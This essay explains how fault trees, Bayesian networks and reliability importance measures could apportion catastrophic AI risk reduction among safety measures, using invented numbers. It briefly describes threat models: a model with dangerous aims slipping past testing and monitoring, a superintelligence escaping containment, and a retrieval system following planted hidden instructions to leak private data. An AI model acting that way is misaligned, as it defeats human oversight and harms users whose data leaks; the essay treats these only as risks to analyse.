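# Attributing shares of catastrophic AI risk reduction to individual safety measures

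## What does it mean to say that a measure "cuts the risk by a quarter"?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophes, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or an AI system escaping the control of the people who run it. A safety measure is a step that makes such an outcome less likely. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or test it before release, and suppliers of hazardous materials can check who is ordering them. People who work on safety measures sometimes put a figure on what one of them achieves. They might say that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, by half, or tenfold.

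Nobody can check a figure like this by counting AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Engineers who design nuclear plants and aircraft have a similar problem, since they have hardly ever seen the accidents they most want to prevent. They usually break the accident down into smaller failures, estimate how likely each one is, and calculate the probability of the accident from those estimates. They map the failures in a diagram called a fault tree, and use it to calculate importance measures, which are numbers that express how much each part matters to the overall risk. Before asking whether these tools can support a claim about AI, we need to know what the claim means, which is less obvious than it looks.

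### An argument about a tenfold cut

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) discussed policies under which an AI developer promises to strengthen its protections, or to stop, once its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Christiano thought that a very good policy of this kind, effectively implemented, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. A commenter found the figure wild, arguing that such policies would lead to a pause of a few years at most and that presumably not every laboratory would adopt them.

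Christiano replied that the figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI, export controls against countries that stayed out, and a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. The commenter had taken "very good" to mean something like the 95th percentile of the policies one could realistically hope for. So the two had largely been estimating the effects of different measures.

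Clearing this up showed that the two still disagreed about how much a long pause and a thousandfold increase in safety effort would help. The commenter at first doubted that so much extra effort would remove more than about 5% of the risk, but later thought 20% reasonable, and raised their estimate of the cut from a factor of roughly 1.15 to roughly 1.25. Christiano said the tenfold figure rested on the probability of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe. The standards would have to identify more than 90% of the cases that really are unsafe. That is a claim about one component, and someone could at least begin to test it, unlike "10x" by itself.

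### What the speaker has to specify

A claim that a measure cuts the risk by a quarter first needs to specify the outcome. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so "cutting the risk" could mean making a disaster less likely or less severe. Fixing a severity threshold leaves only the probability to estimate. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, concerns events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). But a measure that halves the chance of an event with 50 deaths may not reduce the chance of human extinction, so a share estimated for one outcome cannot simply be applied to the other.

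Two estimates can't show what share of the risk a measure removes if they concern different outcomes. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes scenarios of AI development, advocates Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow that development down. In the 2026 podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan, and thinks that under current conditions humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. These estimates don't establish that Plan A removes more than two thirds of the risk, because one is for total catastrophe and the other is for loss of control. Kokotajlo's list of dangers also includes a world war and the concentration of power in a few companies, and the two estimates don't show how much of either counts as "total catastrophe".

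The size of the reduction also depends on the period it covers. Two people who agree on what a measure does each year can disagree widely about its total effect if one expects the danger to last a decade and the other a century.

Then there is the matter of what the percentage is a percentage of. Let P₀ be the probability of the outcome without the measure and P₁ the probability with it. Then

absolute risk reduction = P₀ − P₁

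relative risk reduction = (P₀ − P₁) / P₀

People also quote the ratio P₀ / P₁, which is where "10x" comes from; a tenfold cut is a relative reduction of 90%. The commenter on Christiano's post once forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. The commenter withdrew that view in March 2026, but it still works as an example of the arithmetic. The forecast is an absolute reduction of ten percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%, or a factor of 1.2, and listeners who hear only one of these figures will form quite different impressions depending on which one it is.

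Whether a cut is measured in relative or absolute terms can even change who counts as more optimistic about a policy. A contributor to *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* thought a fivefold cut more plausible than Christiano's tenfold one, and also put the starting risk somewhat higher, too high for such policies to bring it down to 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano's starting risk was 10% and the contributor's was 20%. The tenfold cut removes nine percentage points and leaves 1%. The fivefold cut removes sixteen and leaves 4%, so the contributor would credit the policies with preventing more risk than Christiano would, despite expecting a smaller relative cut.

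Confusing the two kinds of reduction can also make a calculation wrong. The median case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* is a 50% chance of "a 5% reduction in risk". The paper multiplies 500 billion expected years of future life by 0.5 and then by 0.05, for a gain of 12.5 billion years. This is correct if the 5% means five percentage points, or if extinction is otherwise certain. If the reduction were relative and the starting risk were 10%, so the risk fell by only half a percentage point, the result would be ten times too large. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses an absolute unit, the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of doom. In one run of its model, growing the field to an ideal size of 100,000 people would lower the risk by twenty percentage points, and one additional career averts 49 microdooms.

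That last result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field, so it matters what the measure is being compared with. The comparison may be with a world where the measure is absent or one where it is weaker. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that the chance that 500 researchers avert disaster is probably a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 do. If so, dividing the whole field's achievement by its headcount overstates what the next recruit will add. The same goes for a company that already has some safeguards and spends money on better ones.

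One way round this is to state the effect per increment of effort. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 calculation whose author has since disowned some of its other inputs, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort reduces the risk by 5% in relative terms. The author acknowledges that nobody has measured this, and says that whether the entire field lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on this assumption. A commenter added that much past safety research may have increased the risk by making AI easier to commercialise, which would make its absolute risk reduction negative.

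Finally, anyone who gives such a figure has to say what other measures are in place and whether the figure assumes that the measure itself has been adopted. Good screening of dangerous materials reduces risk by less if AI models already refuse to help anyone use them. Christiano's and Kokotajlo's figures are both for a policy that has been put into force, but Plan A gives only a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. A donor who funds advocacy changes only that chance, so the donation reduces risk by much less than the plan itself would.

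### Why anyone wants the number

It is hard to allocate money or a career without such figures, even though they can go wrong in many ways. Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* lists eleven priorities, from alignment research to air filtration against pandemics, picked for how neglected they are relative to their upside. It doesn't estimate their effects. A reader can learn from it what deserves attention. To decide whether the next million dollars would do more good in wastewater monitoring or in the security of AI companies, the reader also needs some idea of shares, however rough.

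Developers of the most advanced models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, commits signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk (roughly, each large-scale risk specific to the most capable models). The European Commission explains that the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce them with fines. In the United States, SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms.

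Developers can largely choose how to produce the estimates. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observe that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. An estimate under the Code may be a probability distribution or just the word "moderate", and the provision on estimation doesn't call for a breakdown by safeguard. But a signatory whose risk is unacceptable has to add or improve safeguards and then analyse the risk again before going ahead, and it would be hard to choose sensibly among safeguards without some idea of how much each one reduces the risk.

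Other industries decide in advance how much a safety measure must reduce risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, describes how engineers do this with Safety Integrity Levels. They first assess the risk, use it to set the level a safety function must reach, and then work out the factor by which the function must reduce the risk and how to achieve that reduction. The study suggests that the capability and safety levels AI developers have set for themselves could be a counterpart. It also says that many of the quantitative methods behind this practice are likely to be hard to apply in a field as uncertain as AI.

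### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with the top event, the one unwanted outcome the analyst wants to understand. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same of each cause, and stops at basic events, which are failures or conditions that can be given a probability without further breakdown.

Gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to produce the event above, as when a room goes dark because either the bulb or the power fails. Under an AND gate, all of the events below have to happen. For example, a hospital ward with a backup generator loses power only if the mains and the generator both fail. Safety measures typically enter a tree under an AND gate, as the generator does, because they also have to fail for the event above to happen.

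If the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the others unchanged, the arithmetic is simple. For events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the second formula, each bracket is the probability that one event does not happen, and the product of the brackets is the probability that none of them does. Subtracting that product from one gives the probability of at least one event. When all the probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same result. Independence is a substantial assumption, though. If one flood can reach both the mains supply and the generator, multiplying their separate probabilities of failure will make the hospital look safer than it is.

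A tree also shows which combinations of basic events are sufficient for the top event. Analysts call such a combination a cut set, and it is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the outcome, at least by that route. Mains failure together with generator failure is a minimal cut set for the dark ward. Those two failures plus a broken lift are still a cut set, but not a minimal one.

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing soon applied it to the whole Minuteman II system and, from about 1966, to civil aircraft. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study split catastrophic reactor accidents into smaller failures, assigned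 each a probability and combined these into an overall estimate. Reviewers later disputed how much confidence the figures deserved.

### A small example with invented numbers

The example here is a tree whose top event is an AI catastrophe, defined as harm above some agreed threshold within the next ten years. All the probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic and don't describe any real model or company.

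Two routes lead to the top event. In the misuse route, somebody makes a serious attempt to cause mass harm with the help of an AI model, the safeguards on the model fail to stop them, and so do the suppliers who should screen orders for dangerous materials. In the loss-of-control route, a developer trains a model with dangerous aims, testing before release misses them, and monitoring during use misses them too. Each route is an AND gate with three basic events, and an OR gate joins the two routes at the top.

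| Route | Starting condition | First measure fails | Second measure fails | Probability of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Serious attempt: 0.2 | Model safeguards: 0.3 | Supply screening: 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 |
| Loss of control | Model with dangerous aims: 0.1 | Testing before release: 0.4 | Monitoring in use: 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 |

Each row is a minimal cut set. The two share no basic event, so under independence the OR formula is exact and gives the top event a probability of 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.94%. Adding the two probabilities would give 5%.

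Removing a measure means setting its probability of failure to 1. Without any of the four measures, the misuse route has a probability of 0.2 and the loss-of-control route 0.1, so the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. This assumes that every serious attempt and every model with dangerous aims would end in catastrophe if nobody did anything about it, which is surely too pessimistic and so overstates how much the measures reduce the risk.

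Removing supply screening alone raises the probability of the misuse route to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and that of the top event to 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 = 7.88%. Screening therefore reduces the risk from 7.88% to 4.94%, an absolute reduction of 2.9 percentage points and a relative reduction of 37%. An advocate of screening could truthfully say that it "cuts the risk by 37%".

But the advocate could also have announced several other figures without changing a single probability in the tree:

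| What the speaker compares | Risk without | Risk with | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening against no screening, other three measures in place | 7.88% | 4.94% | 2.9 | 37% |
| The same, for catastrophes from misuse only | 6% | 3% | 3.0 | 50% |
| The same, over two such decades | 15.1% | 9.6% | 5.5 | 36% |
| Screening against weaker screening that fails 80% of the time, other three measures in place | 6.70% | 4.94% | 1.8 | 26% |
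| Screening against no screening, no other measure in place | 28% | 19% | 9.0 | 32% |

The row for two decades assumes that the second decade is just like the first and independent of it. The relative reduction hardly changes, while the absolute reduction nearly doubles. Over ten such decades, however, the relative reduction falls to 29%, because a catastrophe at some point becomes fairly likely with or without screening.

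The claim that screening cuts the risk by a quarter is about right if the alternative is the weaker screening, but wrong on every other line. As the first and last lines show, screening removes fewer percentage points with the other three measures in place than it does alone, because the model's own safeguards have already stopped 70% of the misuse attempts. But its relative reduction is larger, 37% against 32%. Testing and monitoring together cut the loss-of-control risk to a fifth of its original level, while the model safeguards cut the misuse risk only to three tenths. Misuse therefore makes up more of the remaining risk, so halving it reduces the total by a larger proportion.

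## How can an AI catastrophe be broken down into a fault tree?

The example tree came with its two routes and six basic events already chosen. An analyst building a new tree has to choose the top event, find the routes to it, split each route into steps and decide where each safety measure acts. Two competent analysts can make these choices differently, so a measure's apparent share of the risk reduction may depend on who drew the tree.

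### From the top event to the basic events

Besides a severity threshold and a period, the analyst has to choose how late in the course of events to place the top event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in the form of a bow-tie, a diagram that joins the causes of a critical event to its consequences. The critical event is humans losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Measures such as limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings are on the cause side, while an internationally coordinated shutdown and a prepared incident response are on the consequence side. An analyst who makes loss of control the top event will give the shutdown plan no credit, because it acts too late to prevent that event. If the top event is mass harm, the failure of the shutdown plan becomes another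 basic event on the route to it, and the plan can receive a share of the risk reduction.

The next step is to list the routes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends searching in both directions. Working forwards, the assessor starts from a feature of the AI system, such as its knowledge of biochemistry or its access to the internet, and asks what harm could follow. Working backwards, the assessor starts from a harm, such as mass manipulation, and asks what it would require. A fault tree is built backwards, but the forward search can find routes that someone starting from familiar disasters would not think of.

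For attacks by people, the organisation SaferAI combines lists of actors, targets and attack methods in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Its example lists for cyberattacks yield 560 combinations, so the team models only a selection, guided by past attacks, plausibility and how AI might help. The team acknowledges that this favours familiar kinds of attack. A percentage calculated from such a selection is a share of the modelled risk, which may be much less than the total risk.

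The analyst must then split each route into necessary steps. A step belongs under the AND gate only if the route would fail without it, so SaferAI leaves out steps that would merely help an attacker. It also avoids steps that repeat an earlier obstacle. If the misuse route contained both "the model's safeguards fail" and "the attacker obtains instructions from the model", the analyst could easily count the same safeguards twice and make the route look safer than it is. The splitting stops once an expert can estimate each step, and should stop sooner if there are already data on the result. For example, if suppliers knew how often test orders for dangerous materials slipped through, dividing screening into identity checks and order checks would replace a measurement with two guesses.

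The probability of each step must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The 0.5 for supply screening must be the probability that screening misses an attempt that has already got past the model's safeguards. Such attempts may come from unusually capable people.

### Which events does a measure change?

An engineer drawing a fault tree for a power station can include a pump's failure as its own event, because the pump is a component of the station. AI safety measures are rarely components in this sense. A law, a research programme or a team of monitors changes the probability of one or more basic events, so the analyst has to state which events the measure affects and give the probability of each with and without it.

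Monitoring during use, for instance, appears only in the loss-of-control route of the example tree. Removing it doubles that route's probability from 2% to 4% and raises the total from 4.94% to 6.88%, so monitoring cuts the risk by 28%. But staff who watch for signs that a model has dangerous aims might also notice a customer asking about pathogens. Suppose that without these staff, the model's safeguards against misuse would fail 40% of the time instead of 30%. Removing monitoring would then raise both routes to 4% and the total to 7.84%, so monitoring would cut the risk by 37%. The estimate is higher only because the analyst has counted a second effect of the same monitoring.

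Some measures make the initiating event less likely, and others block a later step. Better training methods might halve the chance that a developer produces a model with dangerous aims, from 0.1 to 0.05. Better testing might halve the chance of missing such a model, from 0.4 to 0.2. Each improvement halves the product of the probabilities along this route, so the two reduce the route's risk equally.

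Better training and better testing before release can reduce risk by different amounts when one initiating event can lead to catastrophe by several routes. For example, a model with dangerous aims might do damage after release, but it might also do damage inside the developer's own network before anyone has tested it for release. Better training would make both less likely, whereas testing before release would come too late to prevent the internal damage. An analyst who leaves out the internal route will therefore undervalue prevention.

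### A tree for a superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI seizes control from humanity. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. Its successors become a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and gain enough advantage to dominate the world. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by the superintelligence. Barrett and Baum leave the size of the catastrophe open but stipulate that humanity's loss of control doesn't count as a catastrophe by itself. If it did, giving the AI safe goals could no longer prevent the top event.

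Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen:

| Necessary condition | What lies below it in the tree | Interventions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Nothing further | None |
| People create a seed AI | New designs, emulation of a human brain, other types | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Failed limits on fast or slow self-improvement, missing containment, escape | Review boards, enhancement of human abilities, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
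| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Three approaches, each with five types of failure at two stages | Encouragement of safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Nothing further | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Nothing further | None |

Barrett and Baum add interventions to the tree as in an influence diagram, where arrows show how a decision affects uncertain events. They draw a separate arrow to each event at the bottom of a branch, because an intervention may work better on some events than on others. For example, review boards might easily spot a large project to imitate parts of the brain but miss an AI that emerges from existing networks. Encouraging safety research needs 30 arrows, one for each combination of approach, type of failure and stage.

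The arrows are only illustrative, and Barrett and Baum say that others could be added. They draw arrows from human enhancement only to the events in which it helps people keep up with a slowly improving AI, although they also warn that enhanced humans might create an unsafe superintelligence. An analyst who put numbers on the existing arrows alone would count the benefit of enhancement but leave out this risk.

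Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the events or strengths to the arrows, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. The tree can still be used to compare claims about shares. Suppose one person is certain that self-improvement can produce a superintelligence and another gives it a 10% chance, but they agree about everything else in the tree. Their estimates of the absolute risk reduction from review boards will differ tenfold, but their estimates of the relative reduction will be the same, because the disputed condition multiplies the risk with and without the boards by the same factor. This holds only because every route in the tree passes through that condition. If the tree also contained a route that bypassed it, such as misuse by terrorists, the relative reductions would differ too.

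Sometimes the type of gate is uncertain. Barrett and Baum label two gates "AND/OR?". One of them concerns safety measures built into the seed AI before launch and measures taken while it improves itself. Either set might be enough to make the AI's goals safe, or both might be needed. Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could assign a probability to each possibility.

The benefit of improving one set of measures depends heavily on whether either set is enough or both are needed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each set fails independently 20% of the time. If either set is enough, the goals turn out unsafe only when both fail, which happens 4% of the time. If both are needed, the goals turn out unsafe when at least one fails, which happens 36% of the time. If better research lowers the failure rate of the built-in measures from 20% to 10%, the probability of unsafe goals falls from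 4% to 2% in the first case, a 50% reduction, and from 36% to 28% in the second, a 22% reduction. Somebody who thinks the two cases equally likely would expect a fall from 20% to 15%, a 25% reduction.

### Gates and pathways in the 2025 models

SaferAI first calculates the scenario's expected damage from four quantities: the number of people or groups who might attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It then breaks down the chance of success using something like a fault tree. The example tree combines the first two quantities into a 20% chance of a serious attempt. Separating them would help an analyst see where each measure acts, because arresting would-be attackers reduces the number of actors and slowing down their work reduces the number of attempts each makes.

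SaferAI's fault tree uses the standard AND and OR gates and adds a CHOICE gate for alternatives that exclude one another. In SaferAI's example, a thief stealing data from a company could send it through a hidden internet channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick. After picking one method, the thief can't try the other because of the risk of exposure.

Suppose the hidden channel works 40% of the time and the insider 20%. Under an OR gate, a thief can try both methods and, if their outcomes are independent, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%. Under a CHOICE gate, if thieves pick each method equally often, the probability is the average, 30%. Searching staff at the door so thoroughly that the insider always fails would lower the OR probability from 52% to 40%, a relative cut of 23%. It would lower the CHOICE probability from 30% to 20%, a relative cut of a third, provided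 thieves did not switch to the hidden channel.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe a route more generally, as a path from a feature of the AI system to a harm in the world. In one of their examples, an AI system can add outside documents to the information it consults. Somebody plants a document with hidden instructions. When the system later retrieves that document while answering a routine query, it follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider. The assessor also considers how harm spreads or grows along the path, for instance because many organisations rely on similar systems.

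They give a simplified formula for the probability of such a path:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if the capability exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse)

Assessors choose a likelihood band instead of an exact figure. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios concern the same group of features, the summary shows the highest risk level so that milder scenarios don't lower the reported risk.

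This is a sensible way to draw attention to the gravest dangers, but a poor way to estimate how much a safety measure contributes. A measure that cuts a probability by a quarter, or even by half, will often leave it in the same band. Looking only at the highest risk level can also hide a large improvement. In the example tree, a measure that eliminated loss of control would reduce the total risk from 4.94% to 3%, but the highest risk level would not change, because the misuse route is more likely and would remain. To calculate shares, an analyst has to return to the individual steps and assign probabilities to them.

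### Trees or networks?

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubt that fault trees are adequate for analyzing AI catastrophes. They reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They did not recommend fault trees, which are traditionally used to judge the reliability of hardware, such as a pump that either runs or fails. A catastrophe involving AI may depend on economic and political conditions that vary by degree and affect one another, so they think a tree of yes-or-no events in straight causal lines may be too simple to give much insight. They add that variations on fault trees could be very useful.

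Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues worry that nobody can yet divide a modern AI model that way. They also worry that a model may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

The first half of that worry is less serious than it sounds, because an analyst can break down the accident without breaking down the model. The example tree includes an event for a model having dangerous aims, but doesn't divide it into events inside the model. The point about degrees and interactions is harder to answer with a tree alone. It is the main reason to consider a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it.

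The third option is an event tree, which starts from one initiating event and branches forwards according to whether each defence succeeds or fails. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins with the release of a model that can design convincing phishing schemes. Its outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

| Method | Direction of work | What it represents well | What it represents badly |
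|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Backwards from one top event | Combinations of failures that are sufficient for the top event | Degrees of failure, influences shared by several events |
| Event tree | Forwards from one initiating event | The order in which defences act, several possible outcomes | The combinations of causes behind the initiating event |
| Bayesian network | From causes to effects, or back from evidence to causes | Dependence between events, variables with more than two values, new evidence | Feedback loops, unless the modeller adds successive points in time |

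An analyst can use a fault tree and a Bayesian network together. Touzet and colleagues propose building scenarios with fault trees or event trees and then quantifying them with methods such as Bayesian networks. SaferAI does much the same, placing fragments of trees inside a network. For instance, if an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeller can add skill as a variable with an arrow to each of those steps.

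Adding skill to the misuse route of the example shows what this does to the shares. Let a quarter of serious attackers be highly skilled. The model's safeguards fail against 60% of the skilled attackers and 20% of the others, and supply screening fails against 80% and 40%. The averages are still 30% and 50%, as in the original tree. But the same people tend to get past both defences:

P(both fail) = 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18

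Multiplying the averages, as in the original tree, gives 0.15. Using 0.18 instead raises the misuse route from 3% to 3.6% and the total risk from 4.94% to 5.53%. Without screening, the total is still 7.88%, so the relative risk reduction from screening falls from 37% to 30%.

A careful analyst could get the correct total without a network. Skilled attackers are overrepresented among the attempts that get past the safeguards, so screening fails against 0.18 / 0.3 = 60% of those attempts. Replacing 0.5 with 0.6 in the tree gives the correct 5.53%.

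But the 0.6 is valid only while the safeguards are in place. Without them, unskilled attackers would also reach the suppliers, and screening would fail against only 50% of attackers. An analyst who removes the safeguards but leaves the 0.6 unchanged will calculate that the safeguards cut the risk by 60%. The network recalculates the mix of attackers and gives 53%, so a tree with the right total can still give a measure the wrong share.

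Networks have drawbacks too. An event with five yes-or-no causes can need 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless the modeller assumes a simpler rule. SaferAI chose not to condition every variable on every other. For example, it doesn't model the likely connection between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. It also leaves out the term that would normally represent routes missing from the model. Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and can be difficult to check fully.

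Koessler and Schuett chose cross-impact analysis over Bayesian networks because they thought it could capture more complex interactions. In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how events affect one another's likelihood. Their objection to Bayesian networks matters most where causes form a loop. If competition leads companies to cut back on safety, and these cuts intensify the competition, neither a fault tree nor a one-period Bayesian network can represent this feedback. For routes to catastrophe that mostly involve overcoming successive obstacles, such as misusing a model to make a weapon, a fault tree with a few added dependencies looks adequate.

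### Splitting and merging steps

Whichever diagram analysts use, they have to decide how finely to divide it. According to SaferAI, small steps are easier to estimate and can reveal where an attack is most likely to get stuck. But it warns that a detailed breakdown will miss some ways of completing a step that an expert judging the whole step would have allowed for. And if experts picture different mechanisms when they estimate the parts, the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack.

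The level of detail also affects which measure looks most important. In the original example, with independent events, the model's safeguards come first, because removing them would raise the risk from 4.94% to 11.8%. Now suppose the safeguards consist of three independent defences: training the model to refuse, which fails 60% of the time, a filter on its output, which fails 62.5% of the time, and bans on suspicious accounts, which fail 80% of the time. All three fail together with probability 0.6 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.3, exactly as before. Alternatively, the analyst could leave the safeguards whole and merge testing and monitoring into "developer oversight", which fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total risk is 4.94% in all three trees, but the relative reductions are as follows:

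| Measure removed | Original tree | Safeguards split | Testing and monitoring merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards as a whole | 58% | – | 58% |
| Refusal training | – | 28% | – |
| Output filter | – | 26% | – |
| Account bans | – | 13% | – |
| Supply screening | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Testing before release | 37% | 37% | – |
| Monitoring in use | 28% | 28% | – |
| Developer oversight as a whole | – | – | 61% |

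Safeguards rank first in the original tree. When the analyst splits them, screening and testing tie for first, and after the merger developer oversight ranks first. An advocate could exploit this by presenting a favourite measure as a single item and splitting its rivals into several.

It is best to define the events in a fault tree around decisions that somebody could actually make. If a developer can drop the output filter and keep the refusal training, the two need separate events. If a proposed law would require testing and monitoring together, a legislator needs to know how much the two reduce risk as a pair.

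## Which importance measure answers which question?

Even when the events in a tree match real decisions, an analyst can rank the safety measures in several ways. A company considering dropping a measure to save money needs to know how much risk it prevents now, while a charity looking to fund improvements needs to know how much more risk would disappear if the measure worked better. Reliability engineers use different importance measures for these questions, and they can produce different rankings.

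The formulas all use the same four quantities:

- R is the probability of the top event as things stand.
- q is the probability that the safety measure fails.
- R(fails) is the probability of the top event if the measure were certain to fail.
- R(works) is the probability of the top event if the measure were certain to work.

In the example tree, R is 4.94% and the model safeguards fail with probability 0.3. The risk would be 11.8% if they always failed. If they never failed, nobody could complete the misuse route, and only the 2% risk from loss of control would remain.

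### The formulas

| Importance measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R(fails) − R(works) | How much does the risk change for a small change in q? |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | R(fails) / R | By what factor would the risk rise if the measure always failed? |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R / R(works) | By what factor would the risk fall if the measure never failed? |
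| Fussell-Vesely importance | (R − R(works)) / R | What fraction of the present risk would disappear if the measure never failed? |
| Criticality importance | Birnbaum importance × q / R | If the catastrophe happens, how likely is it that the measure failed and that its working would have prevented the catastrophe? |

The oldest of these is Birnbaum importance, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, derive it as the rate at which the probability of the top event changes with the probability of one basic event. For the safeguards it is 0.118 − 0.02 = 0.098, so lowering their failure probability by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

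Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on q, the measure's own probability of failure. Haugen and Rausand note that one may regard this as a weakness, since a measure that hardly ever fails can score as high as one that fails constantly. They add that an analyst can start with rough estimates, calculate Birnbaum importance for every event, and then spend most of the time finding good data for the highest-scoring events. In the example tree, the highest score, 0.194, belongs to the starting condition of the loss-of-control route, in which a developer trains a model with dangerous aims. If its true probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the total risk would be 6.9% instead of 4.9%.

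RAW and RRW come from nuclear safety. Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined them in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of how much a reactor's containment and other safety functions matter. They recommended RRW for choosing which features to improve, and RAW for choosing those that most need maintenance and reliability checks.

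Fussell-Vesely importance has two definitions in common use. The table gives the fractional fall in risk, which equals 1 − 1/RRW. Haugen and Rausand instead define it as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) distinguishes the two by calling the fractional fall "fractional contribution". For the safeguards, the fractional fall is 0.595 and the cut-set definition gives 0.03 / 0.0494 = 0.607. The cut-set figure is higher because it includes decades in which both routes lead to catastrophe. Perfect safeguards would not have prevented catastrophe in those decades, because the loss-of-control route would still have caused it. From here on, "Fussell-Vesely" means the fractional fall.

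Criticality importance multiplies Birnbaum importance by q, the failure probability that Birnbaum importance leaves out. If events are independent and the tree has only AND and OR gates, it exactly equals the fractional fall. Engineers use it to decide what to repair first, because a failed system will work again once they repair the critical component. That use doesn't apply to an irreversible catastrophe, but someone investigating a smaller AI accident could also ask what to repair first.

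### Results for the example

| Safety measure | Probability of failure | Birnbaum | RAW | RRW | Fussell-Vesely and criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 0.3 | 0.098 | 2.39 | 2.47 | 0.60 |
| Supply screening | 0.5 | 0.059 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 0.60 |
| Testing before release | 0.4 | 0.049 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| Monitoring in use | 0.5 | 0.039 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.39 |

The safeguards and screening tie on RRW and Fussell-Vesely because an attacker on the misuse route has to get past both, so perfecting either one closes the route and leaves a risk of 2%. Testing and monitoring tie for the same reason. Whenever each event appears in only one route, RRW and Fussell-Vesely can rank the routes but can't distinguish between measures on the same route.

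RAW does separate them, because the safeguards currently stop more attempts than screening does. The safeguards fail 30% of the time, so removing them makes the misuse route about 3.3 times as likely (1 / 0.3). Screening fails half the time, so removing it only doubles that route's probability. On any one route, the measure that fails least often has the highest RAW and the highest Birnbaum importance.

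Contini and Matuzas (2010), in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, give an equation that connects the two ratios:

1 = q × RAW + (1 − q) / RRW

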